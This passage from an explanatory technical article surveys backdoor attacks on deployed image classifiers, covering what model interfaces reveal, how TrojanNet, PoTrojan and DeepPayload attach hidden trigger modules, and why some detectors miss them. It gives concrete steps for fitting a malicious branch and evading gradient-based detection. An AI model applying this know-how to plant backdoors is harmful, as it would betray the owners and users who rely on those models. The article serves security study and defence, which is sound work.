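# Attacks through the input and output interfaces of deployed neural-network classifiers

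## What a deployed classifier tells its users about its inputs and outputs

A neural-network classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sound recording, to one of a fixed list of classes. Engineers train it on labelled examples and then deploy it where people or other software can send it inputs, such as behind a web service, inside a phone app, or in a camera. Whoever sends those inputs has to know what kind of input the model takes and how to read its output. This information is the model's interface. Most of it looks harmless, and developers routinely publish it.

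Security researchers have built attacks that start from what a classifier's interface reveals about its inputs and outputs. In some, the attacker joins a small malicious network to the classifier under attack (the target model), using the interface to learn the dimensions the added network must fit. Other attackers exploit the step that shrinks a photograph to the model's input size, or only send inputs and read the outputs.

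### The classifier as a function

In mathematical terms an image classifier is a function from arrays of one fixed shape to lists of $m$ numbers, where $m$ is the number of classes. A typical image model takes an array with 224 rows, 224 columns and 3 colour channels, which makes 150,528 numbers. Those dimensions are the input shape. The last layer of the network produces one raw number per class, a logit, which can be any real number. Most classifiers then apply the softmax function, which turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_m$ into positive scores that sum to 1:

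$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{z_j}}$$

A toy model has three classes (cat, fox and dog), and its last layer produces 3, 1 and 0 for a photograph. Softmax takes the exponential of each number, giving 20.09, 2.72 and 1, and divides each result by their sum, 23.80, to get 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. This list is the score vector, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score, here "cat". Softmax guarantees only that the scores are positive and sum to 1, so 0.844 does not necessarily mean an 84% chance that the animal is a cat, though developers commonly use the scores as a rough measure of confidence.

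The operator of the toy model can return this result in several forms. A full output contains all three scores. A top-k output contains only the k best classes, with or without their scores, so for k = 2 it would list cat and fox. A label-only output is just the word "cat". A top-1 output with its score gives the caller more information than the label alone, because the caller can see 0.844 rise or fall as the picture changes.

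### What an interface specifies, and why developers release it

For an image classifier the interface has to settle four things about the input and two about the answer:

- the input shape, including the order of the dimensions, since some frameworks put the colour channels first and others put them last;
- the data type of each number, for instance 8-bit integers or 32-bit floating point;
- the value range, because the same pixel may appear as a number from 0 to 255, from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1;
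- the preprocessing that turns an ordinary photograph into such an array: resizing, cropping, the order of red, green and blue;
- the label list, which ties each position in the score vector to a name;
- the form of the answer, whether score vector, top-k or label-only.

Callers need these facts for ordinary use. They can't form a valid request without knowing the shape and data type. A mistake in the value range or preprocessing can be harder to notice because it may raise no error. According to OpenVINO's *KServe compatible RESTful API*, part of the manual for Intel's model-serving software, the server flattens the incoming numbers into a single row before it runs the model and checks only how many there are. A caller who sends 150,528 numbers on the wrong scale will therefore get an answer, but probably a useless one. Callers also need the label list to interpret the output, for example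 to know that position 2 means "fox".

Scores are the only item a caller doesn't need to get a usable answer. Developers release them because different customers tolerate different errors. Someone sorting holiday photographs may accept any label that scores above 0.5, while a clinic may want a person to check everything below 0.95. Scores let each customer set their own threshold, whereas the operator would have to choose one for everybody if the classifier returned only labels.

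Model files also reveal much of the interface, even when nobody decided to release it, because their formats record it. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, stores "signatures" in its saved models that list the name, data type and shape of each input and output. ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, keeps the same facts in its description of the model graph's inputs and outputs. Anyone who has the file can read them with standard tools, and a file inside a phone app reaches everyone who installs the app.

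Serving software passes the same facts on. A model server is a program that loads a model file and answers requests over a network, and many such servers share a set of rules for those requests. Seldon's *Open Inference Protocol* presents these rules as an industry-wide effort and names Triton and MLServer among the servers concerned. The specification, KServe's *Open Inference Protocol (V2 Inference Protocol)*, makes a metadata call compulsory: a server complies only if it offers that call alongside inference and health checks. The caller supplies the name of a model and receives a description of its inputs and outputs. OpenVINO's manual prints a real answer for a ResNet, a member of a widely used family of image classifiers:

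| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| name | resnet | name under which the operator serves the model |
| versions | 1 | versions that a caller may request |
| platform | OpenVINO | framework in which the model runs |
| inputs, name | 0 | name of the input array |
| inputs, datatype | FP32 | 32-bit floating-point numbers |
| inputs, shape | [1, 224, 224, 3] | one image of 224 by 224 pixels with 3 colour channels |
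| outputs, name | 1463 | name of the output array |
| outputs, datatype | FP32 | 32-bit floating-point numbers |
| outputs, shape | [1, 1000] | 1,000 class scores for that one image |

In this protocol, −1 in a shape means that the dimension's size is variable. Neither shape here contains −1, so both are exact. A caller can learn from one request that the model takes 150,528 numbers as input and assigns each input to one of 1,000 classes. The name the operator chose also reveals the architecture, which no caller needs to know.

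The record contains no value range, colour order or class names, and it does not specify whether the 1,000 numbers are logits or softmax scores. A user can tell which they are with one query, because softmax scores are positive and sum to 1. OpenVINO does, however, let a developer attach the label list when exporting a model, and the server then includes it in the metadata; the manual's example is a model with the labels "cat" and "dog". The manual's sample exchanges date from August 2022, but OpenVINO's 2026 documentation still includes instructions for serving a ResNet-50 through the same kind of interface, on a page that also covers serving a language model.

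All of this applies only to people who can reach the model server. Many operators put the server behind their own application, so outsiders cannot make the metadata call.

### Guessing an unpublished input shape

Withholding the shape hides less than an operator might hope. Few developers design an image classifier from nothing. They start from a published architecture and usually take over its input size, and only a handful of sizes are in common use. Kim, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Decamouflage*, a paper on detecting images that someone has manipulated to change when software resizes them, collected the sizes for nine well-known models:

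| Input size in pixels | Models that take it |
|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | LeNet-5 |
| 200 × 66 | DAVE-2, a network for self-driving cars |
| 224 × 224 | GoogleNet, MobileNet, ResNet and VGG |
| 227 × 227 | AlexNet |
| 299 × 299 | Inception, versions 3 and 4 |

*One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) lists several input sizes for most architectures, such as 112, 224, 336, 448 and 560 pixels for ResNet, and 32, 112, 200 and 224 for DenseNet. For AlexNet it lists 256 and 512, while Kim and colleagues list 227. Knowing the architecture is therefore not always enough to determine the input size, and a single guess can be wrong.

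Still, the two lists together contain only twelve different sizes, and 224 by 224 fits four of the five architectures in the second list. An attacker with more than one try would try that size first. Neither list covers anything newer than EfficientNet, a 2019 architecture, and a developer can choose an unusual size. But keeping the size secret would give only weak protection, since, as Kim and colleagues note, an attacker can also work out a service's resizing parameters from a limited number of queries.

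A classifier's classes are harder to guess than its input size, because an architecture has a usual input size, while the number and names of the classes depend on the task the model was trained for. A factory's defect detector, for example, may have four classes or forty. Anyone without the label list has to build it from the model's answers, and will miss any class that never appears in them.

### What commercial image services return

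The claim that developers "usually" release the interface is close to true by construction for model files and model servers, because the file format or the server protocol exposes the interface. For commercial recognition services, the claim holds for only part of the interface.

Amazon Rekognition's labelling call, *detect_labels*, accepts a JPEG or PNG file, of up to 5 megabytes if the caller sends the image bytes directly. The current AWS documentation gives these requirements but not the size of the array that the network behind the call takes. The caller sends an ordinary photograph, and Amazon converts it into the network's input.

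The output gives users much more information. Rekognition returns the name of each label it detects, with a confidence. By default it leaves out labels below 55% and returns at most 1,000, but the caller can change the threshold or ask for fewer labels. Customers who train their own classifier on the platform get similar output. AWS's *DetectCustomLabels* lists labels in order of confidence and lets the caller set a maximum number of labels and a minimum confidence.

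Google Cloud documents a similar response for its Vision service. The sample has five labels for one picture, among them "Street" at 0.87, "Town" at 0.85 and "Night" at 0.80, each with an identifier and a second number called topicality. The five scores add up to about 4.09, so they cannot come from a softmax over all labels. The scores in Amazon's sample also add up to more than 1, with a lighthouse at 98%, a rock at 79% and the sea at 75%. Such scores suit the product, because a photograph can show both a street and night. The textbook vector of $m$ scores that sum to 1 therefore describes the output of these services poorly, and an attacker who needs the complete vector cannot assume that the service returns it.

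These outputs look much like those of a few years ago. *Data Isotopes for Data Provenance in DNNs* (2022) compared the outputs of five products. For face recognition, Rekognition and Microsoft's Azure returned every match above a threshold, while Face++, a Chinese face-recognition platform, returned at most five. For object classification, Apple's kit returned every match above a threshold, and Google's ML Kit returned the top five by default. *HAPI* (2022), a dataset of predictions that researchers collected from commercial services over time, contains confidence scores as well as labels. Some services returned more than this. For example, Google's sentiment analysis also gave a magnitude.

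Researchers disagree about what deployed classifiers usually return. *SoK* (2023), a review of how people evaluate attacks on models they can only query, considers top-k output with confidence scores a good match for most real services, partly because Google's Vision service uses tens of thousands of labels and hardly any honest customer wants a score for each. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting backdoors in speech models, claims instead that most commercial prediction services return only the label. It makes this claim twice without citing a survey.

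An older paper, *QEBA* (2020), suggests how both could be partly right. It presents an attack that needs only labels, and it distinguishes the developer who pays for a service from the person who uses the finished application. The developer typically receives confidence scores, but the end user mostly does not, because the application has already turned the score into a decision. The researchers ran their attack against a Face++ call that returns a confidence that two photographs show the same person, and they converted that number to a yes or no using a 50% threshold.

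The documentation supports *SoK* more than the label-only view for image services, since a developer who calls Amazon or Google today gets scores by default. The label-only view fits end users, and it may fit speech products better than image products, since a voice lock only accepts or rejects its user. Designing for label-only output is useful whatever the market looks like, because a method that needs only the label also works on a service that returns scores, while a method that needs scores does not work on a label-only service. Label-only output is therefore a cautious assumption for an experiment, but making that assumption is not evidence of what companies sell.

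The claim that input and output shapes are "usually released" is somewhat too broad. Anyone with access to a model file or a compliant model server can get the exact shapes. The large image services don't disclose the input shape, though users may be able to guess it, and they return label names and scores for only some classes.

### Adversarial examples, backdoors and triggers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that an unmodified model misclassifies it. The standard case is a photograph of a cat that the model labels "fox" after someone adds a faint pattern of noise.

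A backdoor, which many papers call a trojan, is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, the trigger, such as a small square in the corner of a picture or black-framed glasses. Somebody must have tampered with the model or its surroundings beforehand. Without the trigger, the system works as its owner expects, so ordinary accuracy tests tend to miss the backdoor.

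*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) puts this formally. Write $F(x)$ for the class that the model predicts for input $x$. The model contains a trojan if it is accurate on ordinary inputs and there is also a function $g$, the trigger, such that

$$F(g(x)) = t$$

where $t$ is the target class. The paper considers triggers that work on inputs from every class. Taken literally the formula admits too much. A function $g$ that threw the picture away and substituted a good photograph of $t$ would satisfy it for any competent classifier. What people mean is a $g$ that leaves the picture recognisable as what it was, for instance by pasting a small square onto it, and a response to that square which somebody deliberately put there.

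An effective trigger must be rare in normal operation, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). If the trigger appeared by accident every day, the system would misbehave just as often, and users would grow suspicious.

Terminology varies between papers. NIST calls the trigger a "backdoor pattern", and its glossary defines an adversarial example as any modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. Read plainly, that definition would include an input containing a trigger. Restricting the term to inputs that cause errors in an unmodified model is more useful for comparing attacks, because it separates attackers who had to tamper with the model from those who did not.

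### Where the attacker stands

That separation matters more than any other detail of an attack, and three positions cover the cases.

A caller with query access can only send inputs and read the answers. Any paying customer of a recognition service has this access. Anyone who uses an application built on such a service has it too, but the application gives less informative answers.

An attacker with write access to the model file could be a supplier, a person who downloads a popular model and uploads an altered copy, or an intruder on the machine that stores the file. *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) assumes an attacker of this kind who can insert a few artificial neurons and the connections they need, but cannot see the training data and does not retrain the model. The victims are people who buy or download the altered model.

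The last type of attacker can edit the software that prepares inputs for the model, but leaves the model file alone. For a photograph, this software decodes the file, resizes the image and rescales its values. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Amplification Trojan Network*, explain that an attacker might prefer this approach because developers often package a finished model so that only an input port remains accessible, which makes its weights and structure hard to change. In their example of an automatic monitoring system, a camera's sensor, converter and image processor all handle the picture before the classifier does, so an attacker who can alter the image processor doesn't need to open the packaged model.

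NIST's taxonomy sorts attackers of predictive models by six capabilities: control of the training data, the model, the testing data, or the source code, query access, and "label limit". Label limit is actually a restriction, meaning that the attacker cannot choose the labels of training samples. The first position corresponds to query access, plus control of testing data when the caller manipulates an input.

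Editing the model file fits imperfectly under model control, which Vassilev and colleagues define as control of the model's parameters, because an attacker who adds neurons may leave every original parameter unchanged. Their account of supply-chain attacks, in which a supplier adds malicious code to a model, fits better. Editing the software in front of the model comes closest to source code control, which NIST extends to third-party libraries, so a tampered image-resizing library would clearly count. Tampered camera electronics fit less well and may belong to conventional computer security, which the taxonomy does not cover.

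The taxonomy describes backdoor attacks as requiring control of both training and testing data, although it allows for other routes through the source code or the model's parameters. An attacker who adds a ready-made module to a finished model needs write access to the model instead of control over its training data, but still needs control of testing data to get the trigger into an input.

NIST treats an attacker's knowledge separately from their capability. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what normal use reveals, and a gray-box attacker falls somewhere between. Knowledge of the published interface is black-box knowledge, since every legitimate caller has it. An attacker with write access to a file may know only the model's interface and still know enough to fit a module to it. But knowing the interface does not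 help an attacker gain write access. Someone who learns that a model takes 224 by 224 pixels and returns 1,000 scores still needs a compromised supplier, a careless download or some other way to change the file.

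## TrojanNet: a module added beside the target model

TrojanNet is a backdoor that an attacker attaches to a finished classifier as a small, separate network. Ruixiang Tang and colleagues at Texas A&M University presented it in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*. The attacker has write access to the model but no training data, and adds 32 neurons without retraining the model.

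A TrojanNet attacker can ignore what is inside the target model but needs write access to add the module, so an outsider without that access cannot carry out the attack. A news article by the security company PortSwigger called the attack feasible on many commercial black-box systems, on the grounds that the attacker needs no access to the original network's layers and parameters.

### PoTrojan, an earlier attack with added neurons

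Zou, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *PoTrojan*, had already added neurons to trained networks without retraining them. Their attacker picks one photograph as the trigger, runs it through the model and records the outputs of some layer. A new neuron placed after that layer computes a weighted sum of the layer's outputs and fires only when the sum equals its value for the trigger photograph. When the neuron fires, it corrects the next layer's input by the difference between what that layer receives for the trigger photograph and what it would receive for a photograph of the target class. The remaining layers then compute the answer for the target-class photograph.

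Zou and colleagues inserted such neurons at every layer of two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG16, using five photographs as triggers. The neurons fired every time for their own photograph and never for any of 1,000 others. A three-neuron variant, which responds to any sum within a tiny interval, did equally well.

Zou and colleagues acknowledge that only the chosen photograph triggers their attack. To make the model misread a different picture, an attacker has to change the model again. The attacker also has to read values from inside the network to set up the neuron. TrojanNet removes both restrictions because its trigger works on any picture and its module connects to the target model only at the input and output.

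### Fitting the module to the interface

An attacker can train the module before choosing a target. The trigger is a square of 4 by 4 pixels that resembles a fragment of a QR code, with 5 black pixels and 11 white ones. The number of such squares is

$$\binom{16}{5} = 4368$$

and the module has one output for each. It is a plain network with four layers of eight neurons before the output layer. Tang and colleagues trained it on the 4,368 patterns together with noise, meaning other black-and-white squares and random patches cut from photographs. For noise, the correct answer was a list of zeros. They call this denoising training. They began with patterns alone and raised the share of noise later, which made the training converge faster.

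The trigger patterns are rare only in certain kinds of picture, such as ordinary photographs, where 16 neighbouring pixels are seldom all pure black or pure white. About one in fifteen of the 65,536 possible black-and-white squares of this size is a trigger pattern, so the patterns would be a riskier choice for a model that reads scanned text. The attacker keeps only as many triggers as there are classes to attack, which reduces that risk.

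Fitting the trained module to a target model takes four steps:

1. The attacker builds a mask, an array of the same size as the input with ones at the 16 chosen pixels and zeros elsewhere. It picks out the patch, which then enters the module as a row of numbers. This step needs the input shape.
2. The attacker decides which of the target's $m$ classes to attack, assigns one trigger to each, and deletes the module's other outputs. For a traffic-sign model with 43 classes, at most 43 of the 4,368 outputs remain. This step needs the number of classes.
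3. The attacker puts a zero at the position of every class that has no trigger, so that the module's output also has $m$ entries. This again needs the number of classes, and the label list too if the attacker wants "speed limit" in particular and not just position 12.
4. A merge layer combines the two lists into the answer that users see, which works only if they have the same length.

A wrong guess about the input shape stops the attack at the first step, because a mask made for 224 by 224 pixels does not fit a model that takes 299 by 299. The attacker also has to rescale the patch if the target model takes values from 0 to 255, because the module was trained on pixels that are 0 or 1.

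The merge layer computes

$$y_{\text{merge}} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{\alpha\, y_{\text{trojan}} + (1-\alpha)\, y_{\text{origin}}}{\tau}\right)$$

where $y_{\text{trojan}}$ is the module's padded output and $y_{\text{origin}}$ is the target model's score vector. The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0.5 and 1, and Tang and colleagues set it to 0.7 in all their experiments. The temperature $\tau$, for which they chose 0.1, controls how sharply the result favours the highest entry.

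When the input has no trigger, $y_{\text{trojan}}$ contains only zeros, so the target model's output alone determines the order of the classes. When there is a trigger, a fully confident module contributes 0.7 to its class, while the target model can contribute at most 0.3 to any other. Any confidence above 0.43 is enough for the module's class to rank first, since 0.7 × 0.43 exceeds 0.3.

This calculation assumes that the target model returns softmax scores. If it returns raw logits, the module's output can be too small to change the answer. The toy model from the previous section gave logits of 3, 1 and 0 for cat, fox and dog, which become 0.9, 0.3 and 0 after multiplication by 0.3. A trigger for "dog" adds 0.7 to the last entry, and the answer is still "cat". A trigger for "fox" raises the middle entry to 1.0 and succeeds. The attacker therefore also needs to know whether the model returns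 softmax scores or logits, which someone who has the file can look up.

### What the merge layer does to the scores

Tang and colleagues added the softmax and the temperature because a simple weighted sum would never give a clean input a score above 0.3, and they thought users would find such a model less credible. They report that $\tau = 0.1$ worked well.

Arithmetic from the published formula suggests that it works well only for models with few classes. Suppose the target model is completely certain about a clean picture, with a score of 1 for the right class and 0 for the rest. The right class then enters the softmax as 0.3/0.1 = 3 and every other class as 0, so the top score is

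$$\frac{e^{3}}{e^{3} + (m - 1)}$$

With 43 classes, this is 20.09/62.09, or 0.32. If the picture has a trigger for another class, that class enters as 7 and the correct class still enters as 3, so the top score is 0.95. The table repeats the calculation for the toy model and the class counts of the four image datasets in the experiments.

| Classes | Top score without the module | Top score with the module, clean picture | Top score with the module, trigger present |
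|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 43 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 83 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| 1,283 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.46 |

For 1,000 classes the remedy is worse than the problem, because the plain weighted sum would at least have left a score of 0.3.

The predicted label stays the same because neither the multiplication nor the softmax changes the order of the classes. An accuracy test that checks only labels would therefore show nothing wrong, but anyone who uses the scores would quickly notice a problem. For a model with 43 or more classes, an application that discards labels scored below 55%, as Amazon's service does by default, would return no label for a clean picture.

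A defender who has a trusted copy of the model could check for the added module by running both versions on the same few photographs and comparing the full score vectors. An attacker might choose a lower temperature to bring confident predictions back near 1, but no single temperature reproduces the original scores for every input. The comparison is most useful when somebody has converted the model to another format, because the two files would then differ even without tampering. It doesn't work if the defender sees only labels.

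The code that the researchers released does not follow the formula. TrojanZoo, an open-source toolkit for backdoor research, includes its own version of the attack, and its documentation lists the conflicts between the paper and the code, which its developer discussed with the first author. One conflict is that the original code adds the two outputs without weighting them by $\alpha$, so a module that outputs zeros leaves the target model's scores unchanged. If the same temperature softmax follows the addition, the top score for a confident clean prediction is 0.998 with 43 classes and 0.957 with 1,000, so a defender would have to look for a much smaller difference than with the formula.

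Plain addition has a drawback for the attacker: if the module and the target model are fully confident in different classes, each contributes 1 and the classes tie. TrojanZoo keeps the paper's weights and by default also doubles the module's output, so its clean scores should match the table. The worked example therefore applies to the published formula and probably to TrojanZoo, but not to the original release.

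### How well the attack worked

Tang and colleagues compared TrojanNet with two earlier attacks that retrain the target model. In BadNet, the attacker stamps a trigger on some of the training pictures (a fifth of them in this comparison), gives those pictures the target label and trains the model on the mixture. In TrojanAttack, the attacker picks a neuron near the output, computes a coloured square that strongly excites it, and fine-tunes the model on pictures that contain the square.

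Attack accuracy is the share of stamped pictures that are classified as the chosen class. The loss in the table is the drop in accuracy on ordinary test pictures, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Input shape | TrojanNet: classes attacked | TrojanNet: attack accuracy, loss | BadNet, one class | TrojanAttack, one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 32 × 32 × 3 | 43 | 100%, 0.0 | 97.4%, 0.3 | 100%, 0.16 |
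| YouTube Face | 55 × 47 × 3 | 1,283 | 100%, 0.0 | 97.2%, 0.6 | 99.7%, 0.4 |
| Pubfig (faces) | 224 × 224 × 3 | 83 | 100%, 0.1 | 98.4%, 3.4 | 99.5%, 1.4 |
| ImageNet (objects) | 299 × 299 × 3 | 1,000 | 100%, 0.1 | not run | not run |

The TrojanNet paper reports no baseline results on ImageNet because retraining would have taken too long. It also describes adding the module to a spoken-digit recogniser that takes spectrograms as input, but it shows only examples for that model and gives no attack accuracy.

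TrojanNet's advantage grows with the number of target classes. On the traffic signs, BadNet's attack accuracy fell from 97.4% with one target class to 52.3% with eight, while TrojanNet's stayed at 100%. Inserting thousands of TrojanNet triggers also took a few seconds, whereas inserting one backdoor with either of the older methods took about a tenth of the original training time, which could mean hours or days.

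The 100% result is less remarkable than it looks because the module only has to recognise 4,368 fixed patterns, and the researchers tested it on the patterns it had trained on, always at the same place in the picture. It works more like a lookup table than a classifier that must handle new examples. The comparison with BadNet also involves two different kinds of attacker. BadNet needs training data and a long training run, but it leaves no extra component in the model.

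The module rarely reacts to ordinary pictures, which is a more informative result. In a separate test, the researchers fed it random patches from each dataset and measured how often every output stayed below 0.0001. This happened for 99.85% of patches from ImageNet, 99.88% from Pubfig, and at least 99.95% from each of the other three datasets. ImageNet and Pubfig are also the two datasets with a measurable loss of accuracy. That fits the formula, in which a clean picture's label can change only if the module responds to the picture.

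The paper's text gives the accuracy loss as zero for all four image tasks, but its results table lists 0.1 for two of them. The notes to the released code, *TrojanNet* by the GitHub user trx14, also list a 0.1% loss for ImageNet. It is therefore safer to say that the loss is at most 0.1 points, which an owner would hardly notice.

The attack's main practical weakness is that it depends on the trigger's position. Tang and colleagues moved the trigger around the Pubfig pictures and found that attack accuracy was high only near the preset position in the lower right corner. BadNet had the same problem. They then trained a second network of five layers to find the trigger anywhere in the picture and pass it to the module. This greatly enlarged the area in which the attack worked, but it also adds a larger component to the model.

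The introductory example for TrojanNet is a sticker on a traffic sign, but the experiments don't support it very well because the researchers stamped exact pixels onto digital inputs. A sticker photographed by a moving camera would have to fill the right 4 by 4 pixels after the software resized the frame, and every pixel would have to stay close to black or white. The attack is much easier for someone who can upload a digital file of exactly the input size.

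### Why two detectors missed the module

The researchers tried two detection methods on the traffic-sign models. Both assume that the defender has the complete model and some clean test pictures.

The better known of them, Neural Cleanse, searches for the smallest pattern that pushes 99% of the clean pictures into a given class, and repeats this for each class. If one class needs a far smaller pattern than the others, somebody has probably planted a shortcut to it. In a sample result from trx14 for an infected traffic-sign model, the median pattern size is 64.47, the typical deviation from the median is 13.24, and the pattern for class 33 has a size of only 16.12. The anomaly index is the distance from the median in units of that deviation:

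$$\frac{64.47 - 16.12}{13.24} \approx 3.65$$

An index above 2 counts as suspicious. The other method, NeuronInspect, computes heat maps of the pixels that influence each class and looks for maps with unusual features. Both methods gave the BadNet and TrojanAttack models an index above 2, but the index for TrojanNet was close to that of a clean model.

Both rely on gradients, which measure how much the output changes when someone changes a pixel slightly. Tang and colleagues explain the failure with a simplified model of a backdoor,

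$$y = g(x)\,h(x) + f(x)\,(1 - h(x))$$

where $f$ is the original classifier, $g$ is the malicious behaviour and $h$ is a switch that is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. By the product rule, the malicious part contributes two terms to the gradient:

$$\frac{\partial (g h)}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\,h + \frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\,g$$

On a clean picture $h$ is 0, so the first term vanishes. The second is small if the switch stays at 0 when the picture changes a little, which training on noise encourages. A gradient-based search that starts from clean pictures then has almost no gradient to follow towards the trigger.

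The mathematics removes only the first term. The claim about the second rests on experiments with one dataset and two detectors from 2019.

They also propose a detection method of their own, which examines individual neurons. For each neuron in selected hidden layers, the defender starts from an all-zero picture and searches for a small pattern that activates the neuron strongly. The search minimises

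$$\gamma\,|x| - |f_l^n(x)|^2$$

where $f_l^n(x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ in layer $l$ and the first term, with $\gamma = 0.01$, penalises large patterns. Neurons that belong to a backdoor should need much smaller patterns than normal ones. In a preliminary test on one TrojanNet neuron, the pattern appeared exactly where the trigger goes.

This should work on TrojanNet because the module's neurons connect to only 16 pixels, so no pattern that activates them can extend beyond those pixels, however the attacker trains the module. But neurons in the first layers of an ordinary image network also respond to tiny patches, so a defender would have to tell the two kinds apart to avoid false alarms. The researchers left this for future work.

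### Finding an added branch in the model's structure

Tang told PortSwigger that no common and effective detection method existed, so early defence mattered more than later detection. He also said that even someone who knows a network's structure and parameters may learn nothing useful from them. This describes a backdoor spread through millions of weights much better than it describes his own attack. TrojanNet adds a second path from the input to the output, and anyone who lists the model's layers and connections can see it. The defenders in his experiments had full access to the model, but the two methods they used did not examine its structure.

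Later researchers have examined the network's structure directly. A model file in a format such as ONNX stores the network as a graph, in which nodes are operations and connections carry numbers between them. In *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) recommend that developers keep a specification of the intended architecture and compare the exported graph with it. The comparison should reveal extra layers and direct bypasses from input to output, among other things. It has to cover the deployed file, because an attacker can add a branch when the model is exported, after its developers have checked it.

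TrojanNet should be an easy case for this method, since its module is a single connected branch. Once a defender finds the module, working out what it does is also simple. The mask shows where the trigger goes, and a computer can try all 65,536 possible black-and-white squares there and record which ones change the label.

An attacker can make the comparison harder by hiding the module among existing parts. Childress and colleagues describe an attack by Qi and co-workers, who overwrote a few filters in a trained image classifier to form a tiny hidden network. The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on ImageNet and reduced clean accuracy by less than 2%. Because it reuses existing filters, comparing graphs alone would probably miss it, and the defender would have to compare the weights as well. According to the survey, graph comparison also often misses malicious logic that an attacker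 has split across many layers.

Other defences in the survey look less promising against TrojanNet. Formal verification tools can prove that no input very close to a clean one activates a backdoor, but a trigger that turns pixels fully black or white usually lies outside the range they cover. DeBackdoor searches for triggers without gradients and detected nearly every backdoor in its own tests. But it improves its guesses step by step, and TrojanNet's denoising training is meant to make nearly correct triggers look like ordinary noise.

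TrojanNet would probably survive retraining less well than a backdoor built into a model's architecture, because its ability to recognise triggers lies in the module's trained weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced architectural backdoors. According to Childress and colleagues, one backdoor of this type still worked 96.2% of the time after researchers had reset all the weights and retrained the model on clean data, while BadNet's success rate fell below 2%. TrojanNet may not even survive ordinary reuse, because developers who adapt a downloaded classifier to a new task often replace its final layer, which also removes the merge layer.

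A defender without a reference copy can use a scanner that looks for suspicious structures. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT ONNX 200* describes one such finding, an ONNX model with a parallel path that produces unexpected outputs for certain inputs. TrojanNet matches that description, but many harmless networks, such as ResNets, also contain parallel paths, so a useful scanner has to distinguish them from malicious ones.

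It is unclear how many real backdoors such scanners have found. Childress and colleagues report that a scanner called Guardian examined 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and raised about 352,000 findings in 51,700 models. These findings include unsafe or suspicious issues of every kind, so the total is not a count of added modules. The survey is also inconsistent about added modules. Childress and colleagues describe some findings as the first confirmed examples of hidden branches inserted during export, but they write elsewhere that no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger the branches. The more cautious reading seems right until somebody demonstrates a working trigger.

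Human reviewers do poorly at finding backdoors by comparing code. In a study in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), 14 participants compared clean and backdoored code for two models that process both images and text. Before any warning, 8 preferred the backdoored version of one model and 10 preferred that of the other. After a warning that a backdoor might be present, one participant found it in the first model and nobody found it in the second. Several blamed harmless parts of the code. The sample is small, and these backdoors were better integrated than a separate branch with its own merge layer, but the results are still a reason to leave the comparison to software.

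An ordinary malware scan is unlikely to help either. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's code from tampering with its weights, and recommends malware scanners as the first line of defence for code. TrojanNet falls between the two because it changes the operations that the model performs, but consists of standard layers and runs no foreign program. A scanner that looks for malicious commands would therefore find none. Checking the file against a signature from its publisher would catch the change, if the publisher's own copy is clean.

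Backdoors in the weights can be much harder to find. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove that, for a large class of networks, someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that is statistically undetectable even to someone with all the weights. Unlike a trigger, this backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs to which the model gives unusually similar outputs. Planting it requires control of the training, whereas TrojanNet's attacker can start with somebody else's finished model and a few seconds of work, but has to leave an extra branch in the file.

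## DeepPayload: a bypass inserted into the models of mobile apps

A phone app that recognises pictures without an internet connection has its classifier inside the installation package, so anyone who downloads the app can copy the model. Li, Hua and colleagues (2021) showed in *DeepPayload* how an attacker can insert a backdoor into such a model without the training data or retraining. Like TrojanNet, the attack adds a second path from input to output. Its trigger is a real object that a camera can see from different distances and angles, rather than the 16 exact pixels that TrojanNet needs.

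The attacker needs a copy of the model and some way to get the altered version onto the victim's device. Li and colleagues give the example of a smart camera that watches for trespassers. With the altered model, the camera works normally until someone walks in holding the trigger object, and then it doesn't report anyone.

### Finding the two ends of the graph

Before developers put a model into an app, they freeze its weights and convert it to a compact format such as TensorFlow Lite, which Google now calls LiteRT. The file still contains the whole network as a graph of operations. DeepPayload decodes the file and identifies the input node, which has no incoming connections, and the output node, which has no outgoing ones. The attacker can therefore find where the bypass must attach without any documentation.

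Like other model files, an app's model file records most of the interface. According to *SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), mobile formats can include the labels too.

### From photograph to substituted answer

The bypass has three parts:

1. A resize operation scales the incoming picture to 160 by 160 pixels.
2. A trigger detector, a small network with 30,625 parameters, estimates whether the trigger object is in the picture.
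3. An output selector returns the original model's answer if the detector finds nothing, and the attacker's fixed answer if it finds the trigger.

The detector must detect objects that may fill only a small part of the image. It therefore keeps only the strongest response to each learned visual feature from anywhere in the image, so an object in a corner counts as much as one in the centre. It does this at several depths of the network, with each response covering an area from 7 by 7 to 91 by 91 pixels, depending on the depth.

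The selector has to imitate an if-else statement with ordinary arithmetic. If $x$ is the detector's result, $f(i)$ the original answer for picture $i$, and $o^t$ the attacker's answer, it computes

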